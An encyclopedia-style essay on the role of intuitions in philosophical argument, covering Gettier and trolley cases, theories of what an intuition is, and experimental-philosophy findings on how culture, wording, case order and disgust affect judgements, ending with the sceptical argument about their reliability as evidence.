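# Intuition in philosophical method, and whether moral perception can be trained or revised

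## Intuitions about cases and their place in philosophical argument

In philosophy, an intuition is a judgement, or a sense that something is so, that comes without conscious inference. Philosophers test theories of knowledge, morality and much else against intuitions about particular situations, many of them invented for the purpose. Moral philosophers also write about moral perception, a closely related ability to notice what matters morally in a situation without reasoning about it. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far to trust either, and experimenters joined the dispute in the early 2000s.

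### A case about knowledge

By the early 1960s, several philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, had defined knowledge in roughly the same way: a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) attacked this definition with two very short stories.

In the better known case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact the company is going to hire Smith, who also has ten coins in his pocket but does not know it. Smith has strong evidence for his belief, and by luck it is true, yet it seems that he does not know it.

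The argument against the definition then runs as follows:

1. If the definition is correct, anyone with a justified true belief has knowledge.
2. Smith has a justified true belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
3. So, if the definition is correct, Smith knows this.
4. Smith does not know it.
5. So the definition is not correct.

The intuition comes in at step 4, where Gettier says that Smith clearly lacks knowledge. He explains that the coins in Smith's pocket make the belief true, while Smith's evidence is about the coins in Jones's. On what Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, calls the standard picture, the argument rests on this intuition, though some philosophers think it rests on the reasons Gettier gives. In step 2, Gettier assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification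 passes from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. Both assumptions seem true, and he does not argue for either, so the argument also involves intuitions about general principles.

Gettier's cases, if they succeed, show only that truth, belief and justification are not enough for knowledge. Each of the three may still be necessary.

### A case about killing

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, asks you to imagine standing on a footbridge over a trolley track. An out-of-control trolley is hurtling towards five workmen just beyond the bridge, and only a heavy weight in its path will stop it. Next to you, a very large man is leaning over the railing, and a little shove would send him onto the track. The trolley would kill him, but the five would live. May you push him? Thomson reports that everyone she had asked said no.

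The case challenges act utilitarianism, the theory that an action is right if and only if it maximises well-being. If five deaths are worse than one and nothing else important depends on the choice, the theory implies that pushing the man is right. But pushing him seems plainly wrong. Anyone who accepts that it is wrong must reject the theory, by the same reasoning used to reject the definition of knowledge.

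A utilitarian can reverse the argument and conclude that, since the theory is true, the verdict is mistaken. Logic alone doesn't settle which argument to accept. That depends on how much trust the verdict deserves compared with the theory, which is why the standing of intuitions matters so much to the people who use them.

Much of the interest of the footbridge case comes from comparing it with another of Thomson's cases, in which a bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from the five and onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Thomson thinks the bystander may throw the switch. The numbers are the same in both cases but the verdicts differ, so if both verdicts are right, some further fact must explain the difference.

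Philippa Foot, who invented the first trolley story, had proposed that killing one is worse than letting five die. This principle would forbid pushing the man off the bridge, but it would also forbid the bystander from throwing the switch, since he kills one if he acts and merely lets five die if he does not. Thomson rejected it for that reason. She suggested instead that one may redirect an existing threat from many people onto fewer, provided that the means do not themselves infringe the rights of the person who dies. Turning a trolley onto a side track meets this condition because it would not wrong the man there if the trolley somehow missed him, whereas toppling a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt.

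Thomson here uses verdicts about cases to support a principle of her own as well as to reject others. She admits that it is not clear to her why morality should contain such an exemption, and a good part of her case for it is that it permits the acts that seem clearly permissible and rules out the ones that seem clearly wrong. According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a later article on her work, she came to think that she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution.

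### The method of cases

In the method of cases, philosophers test a theory against intuitions about real or imagined cases. De Cruz, in *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From*, describes it as constructing scenarios that elicit intuitions, which philosophers then treat as evidence for or against a theory. Philosophers also use the method well outside ethics, for example to test theories of explanation. One old theory held, roughly, that to explain a fact is to deduce it from a law of nature and other truths. Given the laws of optics and the height of the sun, one can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow. But the shadow does not seem to explain the flagpole's height, so the theory looks false.

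A verdict on a case is evidence that can be outweighed. Functionalists hold that to have a mind is to have the right functional organisation, and their critics ask them to imagine the citizens of China organised to work together like a single brain. This nation seems to have no experiences of its own. Functionalists do not usually deny that it seems so, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition*. They try to explain the appearance away, or they change the theory to fit it. Philosophers who disagree about a theory may therefore agree about which verdicts seem right, and argue about what to do with them.

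### What kind of state an intuition is

The simplest account is that intuitions are beliefs. David Lewis, an American philosopher, wrote that intuitions are "simply opinions", some of them firmer than others. This account adds no new kind of mental state, since everybody already accepts that there are beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) raises an objection from paradoxes, in which several claims each seem true although they cannot all be. For example, it seems true that removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, but repeated application of this claim implies that a single grain is a heap. A person may therefore stop believing the claim even though it still seems true to her. Similarly, in a familiar illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal. If so, a person can have an intuition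 without the matching belief. Shelly Kagan, a moral philosopher, has suggested that some moral intuitions may be illusions that persist in this way.

An intuition may instead be an inclination to believe a claim, which a person can have without accepting the claim. This accounts for the case of the heap. But many inclinations to believe are not intuitions. Someone who would believe there was a dog behind her if she turned round does not have an intuition that one is there. Ernest Sosa narrowed the account to inclinations that come merely from understanding the claim. Critics reply that inclinations persist, whereas an intuition occurs at a particular time. A logician driving home in heavy traffic keeps her inclinations to believe things about sets, but presumably has no intuitions about them while she drives.

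Those critics mostly say that an intuition is a distinct conscious state in which something seems true. George Bealer's example is one of de Morgan's laws in logic, such as the law that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "either not A or not B". At first it may seem neither true nor false, but after a moment's thought it just seems true. Bengson, in *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry*, treats intuitions as presentations rather than seemings. In a presentation, a person is conscious of grasping how the world is. Woods, in a doctoral thesis, links seemings to psychology by classing them as "epistemic feelings", experiences that arise when the mind monitors its own processing and registers, for instance, how easily it went.

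Timothy Williamson denies that he finds any such state in himself. When he thinks about a Gettier case, he is aware only of a conscious inclination to believe the verdict. Introspection seems unable to settle a disagreement about what introspection finds. But philosophers can use the method of cases without settling it, and the broad definition of an intuition, as a judgement or sense that comes without conscious inference, is compatible with each side's view.

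As it stands, though, that definition is too broad. A person can guess that red will come up, and bet on it, without its seeming true to her. A gut feeling that is only revulsion or an urge may have no content that could be true or false. Someone can feel sick at the sight of an operation without its seeming to her that the surgeon is doing wrong. Bedke (2026), in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, follows the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in distinguishing intuitions from guesses, hunches, blind impulses and vague sentiments.

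Intuition is harder to distinguish from perception. A person who sees a computer on her desk doesn't need an intuition that it is there. But an experienced neonatal nurse may judge at once that a baby has sepsis, without going through the signs, and people ordinarily call that intuition too. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes such expert judgements from philosophical intuitions, and mentions the view that people with the right training perceive that a child is ill much as anyone perceives that a thing is red.

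A conclusion can also seem obvious to someone who has forgotten the reasons for it. Suppose a student once worked through an argument that lying is sometimes permissible, and now remembers only the conclusion, which may strike her as obvious. Talbot (2009), in *Psychology and the Use of Intuitions in Philosophy*, does not count recollections, stored beliefs that come back to mind, or anything that seems true solely because of conscious reasoning as intuitions. He excludes the last because including it would count the same evidence twice, since a seeming that comes wholly from an argument adds nothing to the argument. But the student may be unable to tell whether she has an intuition or a remembered conclusion. Similarly, a philosopher who has defended a theory for twenty years may find its verdicts obvious, and if the theory is what makes them obvious, their agreement with it gives the theory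 little support.

### Reliability, and over what range

The reliability of a source of judgements is the share of its verdicts that are true, over a stated range of questions. The range matters because a high overall score can hide poor performance on some kinds of question. Suppose a person judges 100 everyday cases and gets 95 right, then judges 10 very strange ones and gets 5 right. Her overall score is 100 out of 110, or about 91 per cent, even though she did no better than a coin toss on the strange cases. Talbot's deliberately crude example is a source that is right about every philosophical question except those in ethics, where it is blocked.

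The cases that matter for philosophy include everyday ones, such as whether a colleague who has read the timetable knows when the train leaves, and far-fetched ones. Some critics of the method doubt only judgements about far-fetched cases, to avoid casting doubt on ordinary judgement. Horvath notes that it is difficult to draw the line between the two without being arbitrary. In Gettier's story, for example, the job application, the pocketful of coins and the mistaken company president are all ordinary, and only the coincidence is odd.

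Philosophers also have intuitions about general principles, and some of these are known to fail. It seems true that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it, but this principle leads to a contradiction when applied to the property of being a set that is not a member of itself. In ethics, principles can also conflict with verdicts about cases. To use some of Bedke's examples, someone might think that one may decline to give $5 to save a distant child, that one may not leave a child to drown in a nearby pond to avoid a $5 cleaning bill, and that physical distance is in itself morally irrelevant. She then has to find another difference between the two children or give up one of these views. When philosophers adjust principles and verdicts to each other until they cohere, they call the result reflective equilibrium.

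Measuring reliability on any of these ranges requires some way of knowing the right answers. De Cruz, drawing on Robert Cummins, compares intuition with a telescope. Astronomers can check a telescope because they have other access to some of the things they point it at. If they knew only that everyone saw the same thing through it, they would not know whether it worked. Philosophers have no obvious independent way to check their intuitions about fairness.

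### Fast and slow thinking

Since nobody can watch an intuition form, many philosophers have turned to psychology. De Cruz starts from a distinction between two types of mental process. Type 1 processes are fast, automatic and effortless. For example, a person who lets go of a pen expects it to fall, and does not derive this from the law of gravity. Type 2 processes are slow, deliberate and effortful, as when someone checks whether a conclusion follows from premises she knows to be false. Many writers call these System 1 and System 2, but De Cruz avoids the names because the evidence points to several processes working in parallel. Intuitions are typical products of Type 1 processes. Readers may need to concentrate to follow the footbridge story, but they usually reach a verdict on it without effort.

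A simple puzzle illustrates the contrast. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, and most people have to resist the first answer to reach it.

Fast thinking is not always less reliable than slow thinking. Psychologists picked this puzzle because the quick answer to it is wrong. De Cruz cites a review of studies comparing the two types, which found no overall advantage for either, and an experiment in which people detected deception better by intuition than by deliberation. She thinks fast processes tend to be reliable when they suit the subject and work in the kind of setting where they are useful. Spotting a liar fits that description, since people have always had to do it. It is much less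 obvious whether judging Smith's coins or the man on the footbridge does.

Automatic judgments can still be learned. A native speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical and a mathematician's sense that a theorem is provable both come without effort, but only mathematical experts have the second. Reading also takes long practice, after which people can hardly look at a word without reading it.

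Intuition raises two questions. The first is whether verdicts on cases deserve the trust philosophers put in them, since they come from quick processes that nobody can observe through introspection. The second is whether what a person sees as morally important can change, the way a reader's eye for words does, and whether it can change for the better.

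## Experiments on how stable intuitions are

Philosophers can test whether an intuition changes when nothing relevant to the question has changed, even if they have no independent way to tell which intuitions are right. Suppose people who read Gettier's story at a clean desk say that Smith lacks knowledge, and people who read it at a dirty desk say that he has it. Then some of them are wrong, whatever knowledge turns out to be. Since about 2001, experimental philosophers, who study these judgments with the methods of psychology, have run many such tests, mostly on people without philosophical training.

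Some researchers ask the same question of people from different groups, such as cultures or generations. Others ask it of similar people in different circumstances, such as after watching a disgusting film. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021) reviews two decades of both kinds of study. Knobe counts intuitions as unstable if they vary dramatically between groups or circumstances. He warns against confusing instability with disagreement, since people can disagree about a question to the same extent in every group and circumstance.

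Free will seems to be a question of this sort. Hannikainen and colleagues (2019) described a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and asked people in many countries whether anyone there could have free will. When Knobe reanalysed their data, he found that 47 per cent said yes and 53 per cent said no, with no significant difference between regions of the world. About half of these people must be wrong, but where they live explains little of the disagreement.

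### Culture, gender and age

Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich did the most to start the debate when they reported in 2001 that people from different cultural backgrounds judged Gettier cases differently. Philosophers had treated the verdict on these cases as about as secure as any in the subject. If it held only in some cultures, they had reason to worry about verdicts that were much less secure.

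Later researchers could not replicate the difference. Kim and Yuan (2015) gave 140 participants one of the original stories, about a car, and found no difference between cultures. In the same year, Seyedsayamdost failed to reproduce the Gettier result or the cultural differences that the 2001 paper had reported for other cases about knowledge. Edouard Machery, a leading critic of the method of cases, and his colleagues then put two Gettier cases to people from four cultures. In all four, participants tended to deny that the character had knowledge, as Knobe reports in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*. A further study by Machery's group, with 2,230 participants, supported this, though it also found that verdicts varied with age, personality and how reflective people were.

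Many philosophers had assumed that people are less willing to say that someone knows something when being wrong would have serious consequences for that person. Rose and colleagues (2019) tested this in another large study, with 3,530 people in 19 countries who spoke 15 languages, and found virtually no such effect. People's judgments were similar across countries, and the philosophers' intuitions seem to have been unusual.

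Cultural differences do appear in judgements about names. In a story by the philosopher Saul Kripke, the only thing John has heard about Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem. In fact, a man called Schmidt proved it, and Gödel stole the manuscript. Most philosophers say that when John says "Gödel", he is talking about the thief, because they think a name refers to the person at the start of the chain of uses that led to the speaker. Machery and colleagues reported in 2004 that Western participants were split, while a strong majority of Asian participants said John was talking about Schmidt, the man who fits his description.

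Later studies still find a difference between Western and Asian responses, but a smaller one. Van Dongen and colleagues pooled these studies, which used this story and several others. According to Knobe, 56 per cent of the Western responses in their data and 45 per cent of the Asian ones agree with the philosophers. For some of the stories, the difference disappears or reverses. If each case has one right answer, at least 44 per cent of the Western responses and 45 per cent of the Asian ones are wrong. The disagreement within each culture is much larger than the 11-point difference between them, and it is arguably more troubling for anyone who wants to base a theory of reference on what speakers find obvious.

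Claims about gender differences have mostly replicated less well. Adleberg and colleagues (2015) retested fourteen cases on which other researchers had suggested that men and women differ, including a trolley case and a Gettier case. They found a difference in one, which asks whether a person knows that she is not a brain kept alive in a vat and fed false experiences. That difference is probably real, although one positive result in fourteen tests could easily be luck, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand and another researcher found it again with 720 participants. Busch and colleagues looked for an effect of age on a different case about knowledge, in which someone sees a real barn in a district full of fake ones, and found that people disagreed about it in the same proportions at every age.

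For moral cases the evidence is harder to summarise. Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012) surveyed 3,000 people and concluded that Chinese and Western participants respond differently to trolley dilemmas. Winking and Koster (2021), with 215 participants, reported that small-scale farmers in Nicaragua showed high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, include both among a hundred studies that report differences between groups, along with others linking moral verdicts to age, gender and social class. They give the number of participants in each study but not the size of the difference, so readers cannot tell whether most people in one culture permit what most people in another forbid, or whether majorities in both give the same verdict by different margins. One of the larger moral studies on the list, with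 8,778 participants, is included for a gender difference, although Banerjee and colleagues describe intuitive moral judgements in their title as robust across gender, education, politics and religion.

Individuals within a culture differ in more predictable ways. Psychologists measure reflectiveness with puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball. Among the 1,614 participants in the free will study, 42 per cent of the lowest scorers on such puzzles denied that free will was possible in the determined universe, compared with 63 per cent of the highest scorers. This 21-point gap is nearly twice the cultural gap over names, and with so many participants it is very unlikely to be due to chance. More reflective people are also more likely to deny knowledge in Gettier cases. Knobe accepts these findings, but his claim of stability covers only demographic groups and circumstances and leaves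 out personality and style of thinking.

### The order of cases

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by the wording or order of the cases when the facts stay the same. The most discussed experiment on order concerns a man called Truetemp. Without his knowledge, a surgeon has implanted a device in his head that measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the result. He correctly believes that it is 104 degrees. Keith Lehrer, who invented the story, thought that Truetemp clearly does not know this, and used the case against theories on which a belief is knowledge if a reliable process produces it.

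Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) asked people to rate on a five-point scale whether Truetemp knows the temperature. Some read the story on its own, some after a clear case of knowledge, and some after a clear case of ignorance. Participants were more willing to credit Truetemp with knowledge after the case of ignorance, and less willing after the case of knowledge. The result is plausible because vision shows a similar contrast effect, in which a grey patch looks lighter beside a black one.

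The statistics were weak, however. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the influence has no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The three main p-values were 0.048, 0.043 and 0.054. A study with enough participants to detect a real effect would normally produce some values far below 0.05, so three values this close to it are a reason for doubt.

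Ziółkowski (2021) ran the experiment three more times, once in Polish. None of the three showed a significant effect. Knobe estimates from the pooled results that reading the case of ignorance first had an effect of about 0.07, measured as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In a fourth attempt, with 1,626 participants, answers were again almost identical in all conditions. If the researchers divided the participants evenly among the conditions, the study had roughly a nine in ten chance of detecting even a difference of 0.2. Each time, though, some people again said that Truetemp knows, some that he doesn't, and many that they were not sure.

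The order in which people consider trolley cases affects their judgements about them. Someone's verdict on throwing the switch, for example, may depend on whether she has just considered pushing a man off a bridge. Several teams have found such effects, and Horvath mentions them among the best-known results in the field. Knobe agrees that they are real but says that they arise only in very specific kinds of cases. Bach notes in *On the Limitations and Criticism of Experimental Philosophy* that a person who changes her verdict after seeing another case may have learned something from it.

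### Disgust, clean hands and distraction

In early experiments, psychologists reported that people condemned wrongdoing more harshly after hypnosis had made them feel disgust, after a bitter drink, or in a room that smelled of "flatulence spray". If moral verdicts depend on such passing feelings, it is hard to see how they could be evidence for anything.

In one of these experiments, Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008) showed all participants a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a person falls into a toilet, then had some of them wash their hands. Those who washed judged various misdeeds more mildly, and the effect was large (Cohen's d = 0.85). If the answers followed a bell curve, the average participant who washed was milder than about 80 per cent of those who had not. When Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated the experiment in 2014, they found an effect of d = 0.01.

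Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, then combined all the experiments they could find that induced disgust unrelated to the act being judged. There were about fifty, with 5,102 participants by Knobe's count. In some, participants sat at filthy desks, and in one they watched a woman vomit, retrieve her chewing gum from the toilet and go on chewing it. The average effect was 0.11, which was probably too high because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect fell to -0.01. They also warned that flaws in many of the experiments could have inflated the original estimate.

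Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 people a sweet, neutral or bitter drink. Those given the bitter drink made much harsher judgements than those given the sweet one, by 1.22 standard deviations. With about 19 people in each group, chance alone commonly produces a difference of a third of a standard deviation. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) used the same design with 1,137 people, which reduces that figure to about 0.07, and found a negligible difference in the opposite direction. Chance would rarely produce a difference of 1.22 even in groups of 19, so it remains unclear what went wrong in the first experiment, but the larger one is much better evidence about the drink's effect.

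These failures are informative because participants often did feel disgust. According to Knobe, checks confirmed this in many of the experiments, yet the participants' verdicts did not change. This doesn't prove that a passing feeling never matters, but psychologists who tried hard to produce a large effect found almost none.

People who are easily disgusted in general tend to make more severe moral judgements. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between sensitivity to disgust and severity of moral judgement. The two therefore share about 5 per cent of their variation (0.23 squared). A lifelong tendency to feel disgust may shape moral views in a way that one bad smell cannot, or something else, such as upbringing, may influence both.

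Psychologists have also tried to change moral verdicts by changing how carefully people think. Joshua Greene has argued that people are more likely to give utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas when they think slowly than when they think fast. In 2008 he and his colleagues gave people dilemmas while a stream of digits ran across the screen, and told them to press a button at every 5. The distraction made people slower to give utilitarian answers but no less likely to give them. Greene's group suggested that the participants noticed the interference and made an effort to overcome it.

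Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) instead had some people solve the reflection puzzles before reading the dilemmas. These people gave more utilitarian answers, with a p-value of exactly 0.05. Cova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 729 people and found a difference of 0.14, which was not significant. Knobe treats this replication as evidence of remarkable stability, but that seems too strong. If the 729 people were split into two equal groups, a difference of 0.14 falls just short of significance, so reflection may still have a small effect. Kneer and colleagues provide better support for Knobe's view. They tried making people wait, paying them, asking them for reasons and priming them to think analytically, and found no evidence that any of this changed their verdicts on four philosophical cases, including a Gettier case.

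### Wording

The effects of changes in wording have replicated much better. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The two descriptions are equivalent, since saving 200 means letting 400 die. People tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths.

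A wording effect can be reliable without changing most people's answers. Suppose 60 per cent of one group choose the certain option under the first wording, and 40 per cent of a comparable group choose it under the second. Then at least 20 per cent of people would have answered differently had they read the other version. The share is exactly 20 per cent if everyone who changes moves in the same direction, and larger if some move in opposite directions, because they cancel out in the averages. To count directly the people whose answers change, a researcher has to show both versions to the same person, who may notice that they are equivalent and adjust the second answer to match the first. So the finding that wording matters does not establish how many verdicts it changes, and the number may differ from one case to the next.

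In the early 2000s, it was common to explain the effects of wording and surroundings together, on the view that almost anything can influence people's judgements. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, argues that this shared explanation is no longer tenable. Priming experiments, which try to influence a judgement through some small feature of the situation, such as a picture of dollar bills in the room, have repeatedly failed to replicate. Experiments on wording, or framing, have not, so he thinks framing effects need a different explanation.

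He suggests that the effect comes from intuitions that conflict but do not change. In the disease case, it seems to him that one should take the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second, but also that the right choice cannot differ between the two. These intuitions cannot all be true, but he reports having all of them at once, and compares this to a visual illusion that persists. Evidence that such effects occur in many cultures also fits the idea that the conflict is stable.

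This is a plausible account of what goes on in the mind, but it is less reassuring about how people use their intuitions, because they usually see only one version of a case. Someone who has read only about lives saved has no conflict to notice. She finds the certain option right, though she might have found it wrong if the author had described the same outcomes in terms of deaths.

### The dispute over how stable intuitions are

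Cova and colleagues organised a large project to replicate published studies in experimental philosophy. Most of these studies varied something in the text that participants read, and according to Knobe, 90 per cent of those replicated. He says that almost none replicated if they kept the text the same and varied the participants' surroundings. Psychology has a similar divide. One project replicated 87 per cent of studies in personality psychology, and another replicated only 25 per cent in social psychology, where many of the studies of surroundings come from.

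The 90 per cent is a good sign for experimental philosophy as a science, but it does not show that intuitions are stable. When researchers change a text, they usually change the facts of the story. In one study that Knobe describes, children hear about Andy, who brings home a frog without caring how his friend Janine will feel. The children are more likely to say that he upset her on purpose than that he made her happy on purpose. This is not a framing effect, because the outcome differs between the two stories and the children are responding to that difference. Philosophers may still argue about whether the outcome should affect their judgement.

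The argument over whether intuitions differ between demographic groups began when Knobe (2019), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, cited 30 studies in which a pattern found in one group turned up in others. Stich and Machery accused him of cherry-picking. They say that within a couple of afternoons they had started a list of studies that do report differences, and that it soon reached 100 with help from colleagues. Knobe had referred to only four of the papers that report these studies. By Stich and Machery's count, the 100 studies have over 40 million participants, nearly all from a single online experiment called the Moral Machine. Without the three largest studies, the total is just over 93,000.

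Stich and Machery also say that failed replications give a lopsided picture. All the failures in Knobe's 2019 paper concerned results from two earlier papers, both of which openly attacked the use of intuitions in philosophy and so attracted people who wanted to check them. As far as Stich and Machery knew, nobody had published an attempt to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies that supported Knobe's side. Their warning is fair, because a finding that nobody has retested hasn't been shown to replicate, and a small or careless study can easily find no difference.

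But their list is weaker evidence against Knobe's claim than its length suggests. It counts personality, cognitive style and even opinions about love as demographic variables, while Knobe's claim is about groups such as cultures, genders and ages. A study also needs only to report some difference, however small, to be included. Kim and Yuan's paper is on the list even though its title contains the words "no cross-cultural differences".

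In his reply, Knobe accepts that many of the differences are real but argues that they are compatible with his view. If 80 per cent of people in one country and 65 per cent in another say that a character lacks knowledge, a large enough study will find a significant difference between the countries, as Stich and Machery emphasise, even though the majority verdict is the same in both, as Knobe emphasises. He is most impressed by odd patterns that nobody would have predicted. Hannikainen and colleagues asked some people whether there are laws that the authorities keep secret from those who must obey them, and asked others whether there could be such laws. People agreed more readily that there are such laws than that there could be, even though whatever exists is possible. This pattern appeared in all seven countries they studied, including Brazil and Lithuania.

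Whether intuitions are "surprisingly" stable depends on what one expected. Knobe says he expected large differences and cannot explain why they did not appear. Someone who expected everyone to agree about the Gödel case would instead be surprised by how much people disagree. It would help if both sides reported how many people in each group give each verdict, because counting the studies on each side cannot settle whether differences are large enough to matter. Where these figures are available, as with free will and the reference of names, verdicts vary far more within groups than between them.

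The table sets out the main findings on lay people and how they have fared.

| Influence | First finding | Present standing |
|---|---|---|
| Culture, Gettier cases | Verdicts differ between cultural groups (2001) | Not found again; people in all four cultures of a later study tend to deny knowledge |
| Culture, reference of names | Western participants split, most Asian participants choose the man who fits the description (2004) | Real but smaller, 56 against 45 per cent; both groups split |
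| Culture, trolley cases | Chinese and Western participants respond differently (2012) | Other studies also report cultural differences; their size remains unclear |
| Gender | Men and women differ on many cases | A difference in one of fourteen retested cases |
| Reflectiveness as a trait | More reflective people more often deny free will in a determined universe (2019) | A clear correlation in a large sample, 42 against 63 per cent |
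| Preceding case, Truetemp | A contrasting case shifts the verdict (2008) | No effect in four further experiments |
| Preceding case, trolleys | Earlier dilemmas affect later verdicts | Real, but only for particular kinds of cases |
| Passing disgust | Disgust makes moral judgement harsher | Close to zero after correction for publication bias |
| Washing hands | Washing makes moral judgement milder (2008) | Effect fell from 0.85 to 0.01 |
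| Prompts to reflect | Puzzles beforehand produce more utilitarian answers (2012) | Not significant in a larger study; a small effect remains possible |
| Wording | Equivalent descriptions lead to different choices (1981) | Holds up well; the share of people who change varies with the case |

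## Whether unstable intuitions are unreliable evidence

Some philosophers conclude from results like these that intuitions about cases are poor evidence. Whether they are right depends on how much error the results imply and whether philosophers can reduce it.

### The sceptical argument

The best-known defenders of the argument are Machery and Jonathan Weinberg, who co-wrote both the 2001 paper on culture and the Truetemp study. A version close to Weinberg's runs as follows:

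1. Intuitions about philosophical cases vary with factors that are irrelevant to whether they are true, such as the wording of the case.
2. A source that varies in this way is unreliable as evidence, unless the people who use it can spot and correct its errors.
3. Philosophers cannot spot and correct these errors from the armchair, that is, by thinking and discussing without running experiments.
4. So philosophers should restrict their use of such intuitions.

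As Bach describes their position, Weinberg and Joshua Alexander want philosophers to stop using intuitions as evidence where errors are likely, until they can show that they have corrected for irrelevant influences or that there were none. This need not take much work. Weinberg suggests that a philosopher who relies heavily on a new case might try a few versions of it, in different orders, on a varied group of people.

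Machery goes further in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), arguing that judgements about most of the cases tested so far are unreliable, and that judgements about most other philosophical cases therefore probably are too. He holds that people should suspend judgements of a given kind when most of them are probably seriously defective. He concludes that philosophers should set most cases aside, keeping only those known to produce reliable judgements.

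Machery concedes that the effects are rarely very large, and that Gettier cases do not seem to produce different verdicts in different groups. But he thinks that background or presentation affects verdicts on almost every case, and that small effects can combine. If one wording raised approval of an act by 10 points and one order of cases raised it by another 10, approval would differ by 20 points between the most and least favourable versions, provided the effects add up. Ziółkowski has since failed to replicate the Truetemp result, so premise 1 now has less support than it had in 2017.

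It is also hard to show that an influence on intuition is irrelevant. Bach points out that people in one culture may have had more exposure to facts that bear on how names refer, and that even a hard-to-read font may make people think harder. The sceptic's clearest example of an irrelevant influence is a change between equivalent wordings, because the right answer cannot depend on which of two equivalent descriptions someone reads.

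### How much error a change of wording implies

Suppose 70 per cent of one group approve of an act under one wording, and 50 per cent of a comparable group of the same size approve of it under an equivalent wording. If there is one right answer, at least 40 per cent of the two groups combined are wrong, because 60 per cent approve and 40 per cent do not.

| Right answer | Wrong under first wording | Wrong under second wording | Average error | Error if everyone had read the better wording |
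|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 30% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Disapprove | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

So at least 40 per cent of the verdicts are wrong, whichever answer is right. But the difference in wording may account for only 10 points of this error. If everyone had read the wording that produces fewer mistakes, the error rate would have been 30 per cent instead of 40, or 50 instead of 60, depending on which answer is right. The rest comes from disagreement between people who read the same words.

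The 10 points are a minimum, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. Suppose 20 per cent of people would approve under either wording, 50 per cent only under the first, and 30 per cent only under the second. The approval rates would still be 70 and 50 per cent. But if approval is right, everyone who answers wrongly would have answered correctly after reading the other version, so wording accounts for all 40 points of error.

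In general, if shares *p* and *q* approve under the two wordings, the average error is either (*p* + *q*)/2 or 1 − (*p* + *q*)/2, and the part of this error due to wording is at least half the difference between *p* and *q*. The size of the wording effect therefore does not determine the total error. If 98 per cent approve under one wording and 78 per cent under the other, the shift is again 20 points, but the average error may be as low as 12 per cent. If 60 per cent approve under both, the averages show no effect of wording, yet at least 40 per cent of the verdicts are wrong.

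The arithmetic proves that some verdicts are wrong, even if no one knows which. It does not give the actual error rate, since people could all agree on something false under every wording. It also concerns only one question, while reliability covers a range of them, and some people may be right however the author words the case. Finally, it assumes that everyone is answering the same question. According to *A Defense of Intuitions* (Liao 2007), Ernest Sosa doubts this because participants may fill in the details of a story differently or mean different things by the same word.

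One demanding standard, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires a sceptic to show that intuitions of the relevant kind are false at least as often as they are true. The figures in the example do not show whether this is so, because the error rate could be 40 or 60 per cent. But even intuitions that are true more often than false can be too unreliable for the way philosophers use them. If an argument needs two independent verdicts, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that both are right is only 36 per cent.

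### Perception and the correction of errors

Vision also responds to irrelevant factors, such as a black patch beside a grey one. According to Liao, Sosa and Timothy Williamson argue that the occasional failures of perception do not require people to confirm each perception before trusting it, and that the same should hold for intuitions.

Critics reply that people know much more about when their eyes are likely to mislead them than about when their intuitions are. Someone who doubts what she sees in poor light can turn on a lamp. Premise 2 is consistent with this, since it applies only to sources whose errors users cannot spot and correct. Liao answers that people also trust their memories without checking them each time, although memory is typically less reliable than perception. But people often discover that they have misremembered. A person who is wrong about where she left her keys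 will not find them there, whereas someone who is wrong about the man on the footbridge gets no such obvious sign of her mistake.

Weinberg calls the capacity to detect and correct a source's errors "hope." He at first required it of every trustworthy source, but later conceded that this was too strong. He now thinks the need for it grows with the risk of error and with how much damage an error would do to the conclusions. This weaker requirement still poses a problem for philosophers, because they sometimes reject a whole theory because of one counterexample.

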